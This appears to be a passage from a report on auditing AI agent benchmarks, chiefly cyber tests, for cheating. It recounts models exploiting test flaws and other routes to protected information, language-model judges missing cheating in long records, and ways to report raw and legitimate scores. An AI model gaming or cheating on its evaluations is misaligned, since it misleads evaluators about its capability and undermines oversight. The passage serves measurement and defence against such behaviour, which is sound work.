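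An audit should also establish whether the cheating affected the score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) proposes recording separately whether the test has a flaw, whether the agent used it, and whether the score is misleading as a result. A model that breaks a rule without gaining from it may be a safety concern, but its score can still be accurate.

Audits can miss cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their language-model judge overlooked signs of it in records of more than 100 messages, so they added further checks. AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in them. It acknowledges that its methods may become less effective as models improve.

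Developers' published cyber results may have received less scrutiny. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed reports from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and found no mention of an audit for cheating on cyber tasks. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic excluded cheated runs, but only in software engineering.

When an audit finds a flaw, closing the route that one model used may not be enough. Luo and colleagues found that other routes could lead to the same protected information, so they tested each repair with new attempts and audited the new passes to the same standard. After the final repairs, they judged every new pass legitimate, but they had tried the whole procedure on only three cases.

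Tighter restrictions make cheating harder, but they can also make a model look less capable than it is. CAISI originally told models not to look up any additional information about a software flaw, but later let them download and inspect the program's source code, as human researchers often do. Its cyber tests now let models install software and visit approved websites, while its coding tests run offline.

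### Reporting several scores and matching the feedback

Evaluators can avoid much of the confusion by publishing both the raw pass rate and the rate of legitimate solutions, as Kouremetis and colleagues recommend wherever cheating is possible. Judging by their results, it would also help to report the legitimate rate from a second set of runs with clear rules, because removing cheated passes from the first set can leave a score that is too low.

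A test that allows several attempts should report both pass@k and the score for a single answer chosen without the answer key. The model could choose that answer, or a separate selection method could. The gap between the two scores shows how much a user would gain from a perfect verifier. Scoring a single answer need not hide the effect of extra computing, since McFadyen and colleagues reached the same conclusions about long runs and independent restarts when they credited only the first or last answer.

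During a run, the model should get the same feedback that the misuser would get. If an attacker could copy the program, the model should be free to run it, watch it fail and start again. For a live network, the test should limit the number of attempts and include defenders who can respond. For an open-ended question with no verifier outside the test, the model should not be told whether it is correct and should have to commit to one answer. If evaluators are unsure which conditions apply, they can run the test both ways and report the range.
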